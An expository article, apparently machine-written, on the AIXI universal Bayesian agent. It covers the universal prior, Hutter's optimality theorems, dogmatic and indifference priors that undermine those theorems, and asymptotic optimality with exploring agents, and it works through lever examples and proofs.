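# AIXI and its variants: which guarantees survive when the idealized agent is modified

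## The universal Bayesian agent and its original guarantees

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power that learns to act in an unknown world. The agent considers every computable hypothesis about how the world works and gives simpler ones more weight. It revises the weights as evidence comes in, and at each moment it takes the action with the highest expected reward. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced the model in 2000 and developed its theory over the next five years. The name joins "AI" to the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for the weighted average of the hypotheses.

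No computer can run AIXI, but it is useful in theory because it is simple enough to prove theorems about. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, places it at the far end of its scale of present and future AI systems. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an introduction to the model, Hutter (2003) wrote "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal", but labelled the sentence a claim, not a theorem. The theorems are narrower than that claim and rest on assumptions that no real system meets. Much of the later research consists of changing one assumption and checking which results still hold.

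### The interaction loop

At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The history $h_{<t} = a_1e_1\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$ is the record of all earlier actions and percepts. For a robot, the actions would be motor commands, the observations camera data, and the reward a number from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal.

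A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$ of each action after each history. An environment $\nu$ (nu) gives the probability $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$ of each percept after each history and action. Multiplying these probabilities step by step gives the probability of any history when $\pi$ acts in $\nu$. The true environment is $\mu$ (mu).

In Hutter's setting, the next percept may depend on the whole history, the agent may observe only a small part of the environment, and there may be traps, which are parts of the environment that the agent can enter but never leave. Textbook reinforcement learning usually excludes the first two possibilities by assuming a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action. It often excludes traps too, by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other.

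The agent wants reward, now and later, and a discount function settles how much each later reward counts. It assigns a weight $\gamma_k \ge 0$ to the reward at step $k$, and the weights have a finite sum. Write $\Gamma_t$ for the sum of the weights from step $t$ onward. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after history $h_{<t}$ is then

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) \;=\; \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\!\left[\,\gamma_t r_t + \gamma_{t+1} r_{t+1} + \cdots \;\middle|\; h_{<t}\right],$$

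where $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the expectation when $\pi$ acts in $\nu$. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1. Without the division every value would shrink to zero over time, and theorems about limits would be empty. $V^*_{\nu}$ denotes the highest value that any policy can reach in $\nu$.

The weights determine how far ahead such an agent effectively looks. Its effective horizon is the number of steps that carry all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight. With geometric discounting, $\gamma_k = 0.9^k$, 29 steps carry 95% of the remaining weight, however old the agent is. With $\gamma_k = 1/k^2$, the horizon grows with age, and at step 100 it takes roughly 1,900 steps to cover 95%. Both schemes are time-consistent because the reward at step $k$ has the weight $\gamma_k$ no matter when the agent considers it, so the passing of time alone gives no reason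 to drop a plan. One of Hutter's main theorems depends on whether the effective horizon grows.

### The universal prior and the definition of AIXI

An agent that knew $\mu$ would only have to plan. AIXI does not know $\mu$, so it needs a starting opinion about what $\mu$ might be, and Hutter took that from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s. Take a universal Turing machine $U$, an idealized computer that can run any program, and feed it a program made of coin flips. The universal prior of a string $x$ is the probability that the output begins with $x$:

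$$M(x) \;=\; \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

The sum runs over the programs $p$ whose output starts with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so simpler explanations count for more. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, $K$, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

Some programs print $x$ and then run forever without printing anything else. The probabilities of "$x$ then 0" and "$x$ then 1" can therefore add up to less than the probability of $x$. A probability assignment with such a shortfall is called a semimeasure. For an agent, the missing probability corresponds to an environment that stops producing percepts.

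This prior is a very good predictor. Suppose a computable distribution $\mu$ generates a sequence of bits. At each step, square the difference between the predicted and the true probability of the next bit. Solomonoff proved that the expected sum of these squares over the whole infinite sequence is at most $\tfrac12 \ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$ plus a constant. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the bound is about 347 plus the constant. Because the sum is finite, the errors must approach zero.

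Prediction is passive, though, and an agent's actions change what it sees. Hutter's step was to let the hypotheses take actions as input. The mixture is

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) \;=\; \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}).$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the class of environments under consideration, $w(\nu) > 0$ is the prior weight of $\nu$, and $e_{1:t}$ and $a_{1:t}$ are the percepts and actions of the first $t$ steps. The double bar separates the percepts, which the mixture predicts, from the actions, which it takes as inputs. After each percept, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of $\nu$ by the probability $\nu$ assigned to the percept and divides by the probability the mixture assigned to it.

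For AIXI, $\mathcal{M}$ holds every environment (semimeasures included) whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and $w(\nu)$ is proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}$. AIXI is the policy with the highest value in the resulting mixture. Hutter wrote its choice out in full for an agent that adds up undiscounted rewards until a final step $m$:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \,(r_t + \cdots + r_m) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

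The innermost sum runs over the programs $q$ that would print exactly these percepts given these actions. The alternating sums and maxima average over the possible percepts and choose the best action at each step, working from the last step back to the present one. Strictly, AIXI is a family of agents, because the formula depends on the machine $U$ and any rule can be used to break ties between maximizing actions.

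### A small example

Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers and has only two hypotheses about them. In environment A, the left lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and the right lever with probability 0.3. In environment B, the probabilities are 0.1 for the left lever and 0.9 for the right. The shortest program for A is two bits shorter than the shortest one for B, so A starts with four times the weight of B, 0.8 against 0.2.

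An agent that looks one step ahead compares the expected rewards, which are 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50 for the left lever and 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42 for the right, so it pulls the left lever. If it gets no reward, it updates its weights. That outcome had probability 0.4 under environment A, 0.9 under environment B, and 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.5 under the mixture. The weight of A therefore falls to 0.8 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.64, and the weight of B rises to 0.36. The expected reward is now 0.64 × 0.6 + 0.36 × 0.1 = 0.42 for the left lever and 0.64 × 0.3 + 0.36 × 0.9 = 0.516 for the right, so the agent switches to the right lever.

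With two steps to plan for, the agent also has to account for what it will learn from the first pull. Starting on the left gives an expected reward of 0.50, then 0.548 from whichever lever looks better after the update. Starting on the right gives 0.42, then 0.572. The right lever is more informative, but starting there adds only 0.024 to the expected reward from the second pull and loses 0.08 on the first. The agent therefore still chooses left, for an expected total of 1.048 rather than 0.992. AIXI has no separate rule for exploration and explores only when doing so gives the higher expected total.

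### What Hutter proved

**On-policy convergence.** Let the true environment $\mu$ belong to $\mathcal{M}$, and let the agent follow any policy $\pi$ at all. Then the value that the mixture assigns to $\pi$ approaches the value that $\pi$ really has:

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

Hutter (2005) proved convergence on average over histories, and Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, strengthened this to convergence with probability 1. The proof needs little more than the positive weight $w(\mu)$. The mixture always gives the actual history at least $w(\mu)$ times its true probability, so its forecasts can't stay wrong forever.

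The theorem covers only the policy the agent follows. An agent that only ever pulls the left lever will learn what rewards that lever gives. If the right lever's rewards are independent of the left's, the agent may never receive a percept that corrects a false belief about the right lever. Hutter stated explicitly that convergence of $\xi$ to $\mu$ does not establish that AIXI comes to behave like an agent that knows $\mu$.

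AIXI is **Pareto optimal**, meaning that no policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and strictly better in at least one. Hutter proved this for any countable class and any positive weights in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002). A policy's value in the mixture is the weighted sum of its values in the separate environments. A policy that did at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in one would therefore have a larger sum, which is impossible because AIXI maximizes that sum by definition.

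Pareto optimality is a weak guarantee. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) illustrates this with a self-driving car. Nobody would want to ride in one operated by AIXI, because an agent built with knowledge of roads would do far better on Earth. AIXI is still Pareto optimal because the specialized agent does worse in some environment unrelated to driving. Hutter regarded the property as necessary but not sufficient for an optimal agent. It is even weaker than that suggests, since Leike showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

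**The highest Legg-Hutter score.** Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure the intelligence of a policy by its average value over all environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) \;=\; \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\, V^{\pi}_{\nu}(\epsilon),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the empty history, before anything has happened. In the lever example with a single pull, "left" scores 0.50 and "right" scores 0.42. The sum is just the value of $\pi$ in the mixture, so AIXI has the top score by construction, provided that the score and the agent use the same weights. Hutter had already proved the same property under the name balanced Pareto optimality: if another policy gains on AIXI in some environments, it loses at least as much in others, once the weights are taken into account.

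Because gains and losses are weighted, a rival that loses ground in only one environment can gain in another by as much as the loss times the ratio of the first environment's weight to the second's. If the second environment is ten bits more complex, that ratio is 1,024. The rival could then lose 0.0005 in the simpler environment and gain up to about 0.5 in the more complex one, and AIXI would still count as balanced Pareto optimal. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the weights are justified, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) stresses that they depend on the choice of $U$.

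The **self-optimizing theorem** is the only one of the four guarantees that compares the agent with the best achievable performance in the true environment. In Hutter's formulation, if the values of some sequence of policies converge to the optimum in every environment of the class, then the Bayesian agent's value converges to the optimum too.

That reading is too generous. Leike reports that the theorem has caused great confusion because its original wording left unclear which policy generates the histories. In the explicit version, a policy $\pi$ acts in the true environment $\mu$. Suppose there are policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \ldots$ such that, on the histories $\pi$ produces in $\mu$, the gap $V^*_{\nu} - V^{\pi_t}_{\nu}$ goes to zero for every $\nu$ in the class. Then the gap between the Bayesian agent's value and the optimum also goes to zero on those histories. So if another policy has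 explored well, the Bayesian agent will act almost optimally once it is given the resulting history. The theorem does not guarantee that the agent would have produced such a history by itself.

That assurance requires the condition to hold on the agent's own histories. Hutter showed that it does for ergodic MDPs, those in which some policy visits every state again and again, if the agent's mixture contains only such MDPs and its effective horizon grows without limit. A policy can then explore from scratch at any time and spend only a vanishing share of its horizon doing so. Discount weights of $1/k^2$ make the horizon grow this way, but geometric discounting, which nearly everyone uses, does not.

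No such result exists for the class that defines AIXI. Suppose one environment gives a reward of 1 forever if the first action is "left" and 0 forever if it is "right", and a second does the reverse. Both are computable, and every policy does badly in at least one of them. Hutter acknowledged that no universal agent can be self-optimizing in general.

### Asymptotic optimality

The two mirrored environments suggest a less strict standard, under which the agent must eventually do as well as possible from wherever it has ended up, rather than from the beginning. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the standard strong and weak definitions of this idea. In the table, the histories are always the agent's own, and "the gap" is $V^*_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})$.

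| Notion | What must hold in every environment $\mu$ of the class |
|---|---|
| Strong asymptotic optimality | The gap goes to zero with probability 1 |
| Asymptotic optimality in mean | The expected gap goes to zero |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | The average of the gap over the first $t$ steps goes to zero with probability 1 |
| Probably approximately correct | With high probability the gap stays below a chosen size after a known number of steps |
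| Sublinear regret | The total reward lost by step $m$, against the best policy from the start, grows more slowly than $m$ |

An example adapted from Leike separates the strong notion from the weak one. One lever always gives reward 1, the other always gives 0, and the agent pulls the bad lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It makes ten bad pulls in the first thousand steps, and their share keeps falling toward zero, so the average gap also goes to zero and the agent satisfies the weak notion. But with geometric discounting at rate $\gamma$, the gap at each bad pull is at least $1-\gamma$. Since the bad pulls never end, the gap itself does not go to zero, and the agent fails the strong notion.

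AIXI does not explore enough to be weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, although Hutter had conjectured that it was. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) constructs a different agent that meets the stricter standard of strong asymptotic optimality in every computable environment, provided the effective horizon is bounded.

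### Optimality, convergence and safety

AIXI's Pareto optimality and top Legg-Hutter score describe its standing relative to a class of environments and, for the score, a set of weights. Both hold before the agent has taken any action, and both would still hold if AIXI did terribly in the true environment. Genewein and colleagues note that no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior, but that AIXI does not earn the most reward in every environment.

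On-policy convergence, the self-optimizing theorem and asymptotic optimality do concern the true environment, but they only describe behavior in the limit. None of them bounds how much the agent loses, or how much damage it does, along the way.

A safety guarantee would be a different kind of result, such as a bound on the probability that the agent ever enters a trap, or a proof that it leaves some part of the world alone. Hutter's original theorems include no such guarantee, and an agent can be asymptotically optimal without being safe. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) notes that an agent in a trap may have very poor future rewards and still count as optimal, since no policy does better from inside the trap. If an agent enters a state of permanent zero reward at step one, its gap from the optimal value is exactly zero from step two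 onward, even though its regret may grow by a full point at every step.

The theorems also hold regardless of what the reward represents. If every reward $r$ is replaced by $1-r$, all the proofs remain valid without changes, but the agent now pursues the opposite of what it pursued before.

### The parts that can be changed

Many parts of AIXI's definition can be changed independently. A different universal machine gives the prior different weights. AIXI explores only when expected reward favours it, but a designer could force it to explore more. The environment class includes traps, where mistakes are irreversible, and a designer could exclude these or give the agent some protection against them. The discount weights need not be time-consistent, and the agent could seek information about its environment instead of reward.

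Other parts, such as the reward channel, are easier to overlook because the formula has no symbol for them. The agent receives the reward as an input, and anything that makes it high counts as success in the model. The agent's code never changes, and its computation uses no resources and takes no time. It plans as if it will choose the best action at every future step, rather than predicting what it will actually do.

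The framework also assumes that the agent and its environment are separate and interact only through actions and percepts. Leike calls this the dualistic model and finds it accurate for a program that plays chess, but often false for agents in the real world, whose hardware is part of the environment they act on. AIXI cannot correctly represent a world that contains it, because it considers only computable hypotheses and is itself incomputable.

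## Changing the prior

The universal prior depends on the machine $U$ that runs the programs, and Hutter's definition does not specify which machine to use. The choice has little effect on prediction in the long run, but some choices of $U$ make AIXI follow a bad policy forever without discovering that it is bad.

### Why prediction tolerates any machine

Suppose $U$ and $V$ are universal machines and a $c$-bit compiler lets $U$ run programs written for $V$. Every program for $V$ then becomes a program for $U$ that is $c$ bits longer, so the prior built on $U$ gives every string at least $2^{-c}$ times the probability that the prior built on $V$ gives it. The same holds in the other direction with another constant. This is the invariance theorem. Solomonoff's bound on the total prediction error grows with $K(\mu)$, so changing the machine adds a fixed amount to the bound, however long the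 sequence is.

A fixed amount can still be large. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an example. If $s$ is the result of a million coin tosses, an ordinary machine almost certainly has no short program for $s$ and gives it a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. A second machine prints $s$ if its program is the single bit 0. If the program starts with 1, the machine drops that bit and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. This second machine is also universal, and it gives $s$ a probability above one half. Ordinary programs need one extra bit to run on the second machine, but its programs can need about a million extra bits to run on the ordinary machine, which would raise Solomonoff's bound by about 347,000.

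Changing the universal machine changes the prior, but the predictor's errors still die out, because it sees each next bit regardless of what it predicted. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the field's usual practice of proving only theorems that hold for every universal machine. The choice of machine matters more for a predictor that only approximates the mixture, as a trained neural network might. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) derives an error bound for such a predictor when the test tasks come from a different machine's prior. The bound keeps its form, but the approximation error is multiplied by up to $4^c$, where $c$ is the difference between the machines in bits. When they differ by only 10 bits, $4^c$ is about a million.

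### The dogmatic prior

An agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, so a false belief can lead it to avoid the evidence that would correct it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter) uses this problem to prove that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

Choose any computable policy $\pi$, such as "always pull the left lever", and a small number $\varepsilon$. Let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture. The construction adds one environment, $\nu$. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ produces percepts with exactly the probabilities that $\xi$ gives them. From the first deviation onward, $\nu$ gives reward 0 forever. The new mixture is

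$$\xi' \;=\; \tfrac12\,\nu \;+\; \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

This mixture is still universal because every environment keeps at least $\varepsilon/2$ times its old weight. The weights need not add up to 1, because updating rescales them. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the threat $\nu$ starts with weight 0.5 and the ordinary mixture with weight 0.05.

Suppose the agent has followed $\pi$ so far and has the history $h$. Both parts of the mixture gave that history the same probability, so it cancels in Bayes' rule:

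$$\frac{\tfrac12\,\nu(h)}{\tfrac12\,\nu(h)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)} \;=\; \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon} \;\approx\; 0.91.$$

The weight on the threat is 0.91 after one step and 0.91 after a billion steps. Obedience never supplies any evidence against it.

Continuing with $\pi$ is worth $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$, since $\nu$ and $\xi$ assign the same probabilities to what follows if the agent does so. Deviating is worth 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its expected value is at most 0.91 × 0 + 0.09 × 1 = 0.09. AIXI with this prior will therefore stick to $\pi$ at every history $h$ where $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h) > 0.1$.

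Suppose the left lever gives reward 1 with probability 0.3 and the right lever gives it every time. Once the agent has learned the left lever's rate, it expects 0.3 from pulling left and at most 0.09 from pulling right. A single pull of the right lever would refute $\nu$, but the agent never pulls it, so it permanently loses an average of 0.7 reward per step.

AIXI deviates from $\pi$ only when the expected value of following $\pi$ falls to about $\varepsilon$ or below, and whoever designs the prior can choose $\varepsilon$. With geometric discounting at 0.9, the first 44 steps carry more than 99% of the weight. Only finitely many histories are that short, and the expected reward under $\xi$ is positive after each of them. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the smallest of those expectations, AIXI follows $\pi$ for all 44 steps. Its value at the start is then within 0.01 of the value of $\pi$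 in every environment.

The result covers tasks that look easy, such as earning a point for every bit predicted correctly. AIXI can be dogmatic about a policy that gets only every third bit right and so score a third, while random guessing would average a half. Leike later showed that the problem also arises in other environment classes. The original proof needs a class that contains its own mixture. Leike's version removes this requirement by pairing each environment with an otherwise identical one that punishes deviation from the policy.

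*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the result to groups of Bayesian agents. In a subjective Nash equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one given its own beliefs, and nothing it observes contradicts them. The paper proves that for any multi-agent environment and any set of deterministic policies, some set of beliefs makes those policies such an equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer had shown a stronger result for repeated games in which all players know their own payoffs and see every move. Bayesian players in these games approach an ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which each policy is best against what the others really do, if their priors give positive weight to what actually happens. This convergence guarantee fails when agents are unsure about their own rewards, because they can then believe in a punishment that does not exist.

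### The indifference prior

A second construction makes AIXI indifferent between all actions if it counts only the rewards within a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps. With two possible actions, the new machine reads the first $m$ bits of each program as a mask and swaps the agent's action at step $k$ whenever the $k$-th mask bit is 1. All masks are equally likely, so the prior includes a version of each hypothesis for every pattern of swaps, all with equal weight.

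In the lever example with a single pull, environment A gives a reward of 0.6 for the left lever and 0.3 for the right. Its copy swaps these rewards, so each lever averages 0.45 across the two. Each lever averages 0.5 across B and its copy. The expected reward is therefore 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.46 for either lever. Every policy is optimal, and AIXI's action depends only on the tie-breaking rule. The construction depends on the lifetime $m$ and fails if $m$ grows while the machine stays the same.

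### What happens to AIXI's optimality

AIXI's top Legg-Hutter score depends on the agent and the score using the same prior. If the priors differ, AIXI's score can fall almost anywhere in the possible range. A policy that minimizes expected reward gets the lowest possible score. No program computes that policy exactly, but a computable policy can get arbitrarily close to its score by storing its first actions in a lookup table. Making AIXI dogmatic about this computable policy can therefore bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum.

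For any computable policy, even one that does nothing, some universal prior gives it a score within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum. It is even easier to construct a prior that gives a particular version of AIXI a low score. The prior puts weight $1-\varepsilon$ on an environment that gives reward 0 forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and reward 1 forever otherwise. AIXI then scores at most $\varepsilon$, and every policy that begins differently scores at least $1-\varepsilon$.

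The ranking of agents depends on the language used to measure program length. Genewein and colleagues write that the universal prior is "not an arbitrary choice", and there may be good reasons to give shorter programs more weight, but those reasons do not determine which language to use.

Pareto optimality does not depend on the prior, but every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so the property does not distinguish AIXI from any other agent. Suppose a rival does at least as well as some policy $\pi$ in every computable environment and better in one. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history that both can produce. Some environment replays the percepts of that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s next action and 0 forever if it does not. This environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because defining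 it takes only a finite list of percepts and one action. The rival does worse than $\pi$ in it, which contradicts the assumption. Leike and Hutter call such constructions "buddy environments", and Leike extended the proof to policies that randomize. A buddy environment needs only finitely many states, so the result already holds in much smaller classes.

### What survives

On-policy convergence survives, because $\xi'$ still gives the true environment positive weight. The agent stuck on the left lever correctly predicts that it will earn 0.3 per step.

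The guarantee for sequence prediction survives a dogmatic prior if the agent looks only one step ahead. Such a prior controls an agent only while the agent expects enough reward from obeying it. An agent that looks further ahead will accept wrong guesses for the reward it expects from the right ones, but one that cares only about the next reward expects almost nothing from a guess it has learned is wrong, so it has nothing to lose by deviating.

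Hutter's result for mixtures of ergodic MDPs also survives. If the effective horizon grows without bound, the Bayesian agent is strongly asymptotically optimal whatever the weights. An ergodic environment has no permanent hell, and a growing horizon eventually becomes longer than any temporary one. Leike points out that the problem returns when the horizon is bounded. A punishment that lasts the whole horizon then deters the agent almost as much as an eternal one.

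Leike and Hutter conclude that, for the class of all computable environments, AIXI has no nontrivial optimality property that holds regardless of the choice of universal Turing machine. Agents that explore more can do better.

### Are the bad machines unnatural?

One could object that nobody would choose such a machine. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines should count as unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One proposal is to require short compilers in both directions between the chosen machine and an ordinary one, $U$. The table gives upper bounds for the two bad priors and approximate figures for Müller's coin-toss machine. $K(U)$ is the length of the shortest program for $U$ on itself.

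| Machine | Bits needed to run it on $U$ | Bits needed to run $U$ on it |
|---|---|---|
| Müller's machine with a memorized string | About 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Indifference prior for lifetime $m$ | $K(U) + K(m)$ + constant | $m$ |
| Dogmatic prior for policy $\pi$ | $K(U) + K(\pi) + K(\varepsilon)$ + constant | $-\log_2 \varepsilon$, rounded up |

The test rules out Müller's machine. It also casts doubt on the indifference prior for a long-lived agent, because the known compiler takes 1,000 bits for a lifetime of 1,000 steps. But it does not rule out a dogmatic prior for a simple policy. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, running $U$ on the dogmatic machine takes at most 4 extra bits, and the policy "always pull the left lever" adds very little to the compiler in the other direction. The test also needs an ordinary machine to measure from, so it only moves the choice to that machine, as Leike and Hutter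 note.

Müller tried to do without a reference machine. He proposed that unnatural machines should be hard to emulate. When any universal machine reads random bits, after each bit it behaves on the remaining input like some other machine, so the bits produce a random walk from machine to machine. If the walk settled into a stable distribution, the share of time spent at each machine would measure how natural that machine is.

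No stable distribution exists. Müller constructed an endless chain of universal machines, each of which emulates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1, so the walk may move along the chain forever and never return. Some restricted sets of machines do have a stable distribution, but then one has to choose the set. Müller also argued more generally that applying any computable renaming of output strings to every machine leaves the way they emulate one another unchanged, so emulation alone cannot favour one naming scheme over another. Müller concluded that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. The argument is strong against a purely mathematical criterion, but weaker against someone who holds, on other grounds, that some encodings are more sensible than others.

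Recent work mostly takes that route. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that people agree on a "Schelling point" machine, one that everyone would expect everyone else to pick. The exact choice matters little if the programs used in the paper's proofs are short on that machine. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes an approach by Sunehag and Hutter, who started from one machine and built better ones by making high-utility programs short. Agreement would make Legg-Hutter scores comparable, but it would not show that AIXI behaves well on the agreed machine. Designing for utility requires first judging what is useful. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff induction* (2026) describes a common Bayesian view that any justification of induction is relative to a prior, so no prior is truly universal, though he notes that philosophers dispute this. Leike and Hutter's conclusion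 that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence fits the Bayesian view.

The reply about unnatural machines still has some weight. The dogmatic prior proves that bad machines exist, which rules out an invariance theorem, but it does not show that AIXI would be dogmatic on a machine that wasn't chosen to make it so. An ordinary prior also includes environments that punish deviating from $\pi$, but it includes others that punish following $\pi$, and there is no obvious reason why these punishments should favour one policy overall. Even on a natural machine, however, AIXI would not be asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, because that failure holds for every universal prior.

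Averaging over all machines replaces the choice of machine with a choice of weights. Young (2026) proved in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that the weighted averages that include every universal prior are exactly the universal priors themselves, so the dogmatic priors are among the possible averages. Young's predictor can also update the weights on a dataset, and its average excess error goes to zero as the dataset grows. For an agent, the source of the data matters. Its own history of obeying fits $\nu$ and $\xi$ equally well, so it changes nothing, but a single record of someone pulling the right lever and getting a reward would refute the threat.

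## Adding exploration

With the dogmatic prior, AIXI never tries the action that would correct its beliefs, though trying it once would be enough. Designers can add exploration, so that the agent sometimes acts to learn even when its current beliefs favour another action. Some exploring agents eventually act optimally in every computable environment, whatever universal prior they start with. They may lose a lot of reward before then, and in environments with traps they may never be able to earn it back.

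### Why a Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring

Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI, with any fixed universal prior, is not weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. As *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* explains, the key idea of the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments.

For example, an agent with a geometric discount factor of 0.9 chooses between "up", which always gives a reward of 0.5, and "down". Its prior puts probability 1/2 on the hypothesis that down always gives 0. In the other hypotheses, down gives 0 before step $k$ and 1 from step $k$ onward. The hypothesis with $k=1$ has probability 1/4, $k=2$ has 1/8, and so on.

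Suppose the agent tries down at step 4 and gets 0. That rules out every $k$ up to 4, and the probability that down will ever yield a reward falls to 1/17, or about 6%. Another try lowers the agent's value by 0.05 if down never yields a reward and raises it by at most 0.5 if it does, so trying again is worthwhile only if that probability exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. The agent therefore never tries down again. If down starts yielding a reward at step 5, the agent gets 0.5 per step forever when it could have gotten 1.

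Stopping exploration was the right decision according to the agent's own prior. In *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), Orseau described AIXI's behaviour as suboptimal in a certain sense but "still the most rational one". Leike traces the problem to the start of the agent's life, when it knows little and relies heavily on its prior. If it explores too little at that stage, it keeps the prior's bias.

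### What deterministic agents cannot do

Tor Lattimore and Hutter asked in 2011 whether any other agent could do better. They considered policies that do not randomize, acting in the class of all deterministic computable environments, and proved three negative results:

- If the discount function is computable, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal.
- No computable policy is weakly asymptotically optimal.
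- With discount weights $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$, no policy is weakly asymptotically optimal, even an incomputable one.

The proof that strong optimality is impossible again uses the actions up and down. A block is a run of steps just long enough to carry more than a quarter of the remaining discount weight. With geometric discounting at 0.9, a block is three steps long. Suppose some policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal.

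1. In environment $\mu$, up always gives 1/2 and down always gives 0, so the optimal value is 1/2. If $\pi$ plays down for a whole block, its value at the start of that block is at most 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. The gap of 1/8 can occur only finitely often, so after some step $T$ the policy never plays down for a whole block again.
2. Environment $\nu$ gives the same rewards as $\mu$, with one exception. If the agent plays down for a whole block after step $T$, down gives 1 from the last step of that block onward.
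3. In $\nu$, $\pi$ never completes a block. It receives the same rewards as in $\mu$ and takes the same actions, so its value after $T$ is at most 1/2.
4. A policy that switches to down and stays there gives up at most a quarter of the remaining weight before the reward of 1 begins. Its value is at least 3/4.

The gap in $\nu$ is therefore at least 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4 at every step after $T$, which contradicts the assumption. With a discount factor of 0.9, the third down already gives a reward, so switching has value 0.81 and the gap is at least 0.31.

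The result about computable policies has a shorter proof. An environment can run the program that computes the policy and give reward 1 only for actions the policy does not take, so the policy earns 0 forever. This environment is about as complex as the policy, and Lattimore and Hutter thought the real world is generally not so adversarial. They added that an environment containing another learning agent could be an exception.

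The result for the weights $1/(k(k+1))$ concerns agents that become more farsighted with age. At step $t$, the steps from $t$ to $2t-1$ carry half of the remaining weight, so an agent at step 1,000 gives half of its remaining weight to the next thousand steps. Suppose up gives 1/2 and down gives 1/4, but playing down from some step $t$ all the way to step $2t$ might unlock a reward of 1. If an agent tests this infinitely often in a world where nothing unlocks, its average value repeatedly falls at least 1/64 short of the optimum. An agent that eventually stops testing can miss a real reward, and the gap is then at least 1/8 at every later step.

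### Why randomizing helps

The proof against strong optimality depends on the step $T$. A deterministic policy in a deterministic environment produces only one history, so if it completes finitely many blocks of down, there is a definite last block. A randomized policy need not have one.

Suppose a policy plays down with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, independently of its other steps. The probability of three downs in a row is then about $1/t$. The sum of $1/t$ over all steps is infinite, so the policy completes infinitely many blocks with probability 1 and would discover the hidden reward in $\nu$. But it plays down only 1% of the time at step 1,000,000, and its gap in $\mu$ keeps shrinking toward zero. A fixed exploration rate, as in epsilon-greedy universal agents, would also complete the blocks but would leave a permanent gap in $\mu$.

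The abstract of *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* states that no agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal, but this holds only for deterministic policies. Summaries that list strong asymptotic optimality as impossible are out of date. Whether a randomizing policy could achieve it was still an open question in 2016, and in 2019 Cohen and colleagues showed that an agent called Inq (Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner) does.

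### How the exploring agents work

| Agent | When it explores | Guarantee | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst explorer | At random times, in ever longer bursts | Weak asymptotic optimality | Deterministic computable environments, geometric discounting |
| BayesExp | When it expects to learn more than a threshold amount | Weak asymptotic optimality | Computable environments, effective horizon growing more slowly than $t$ |
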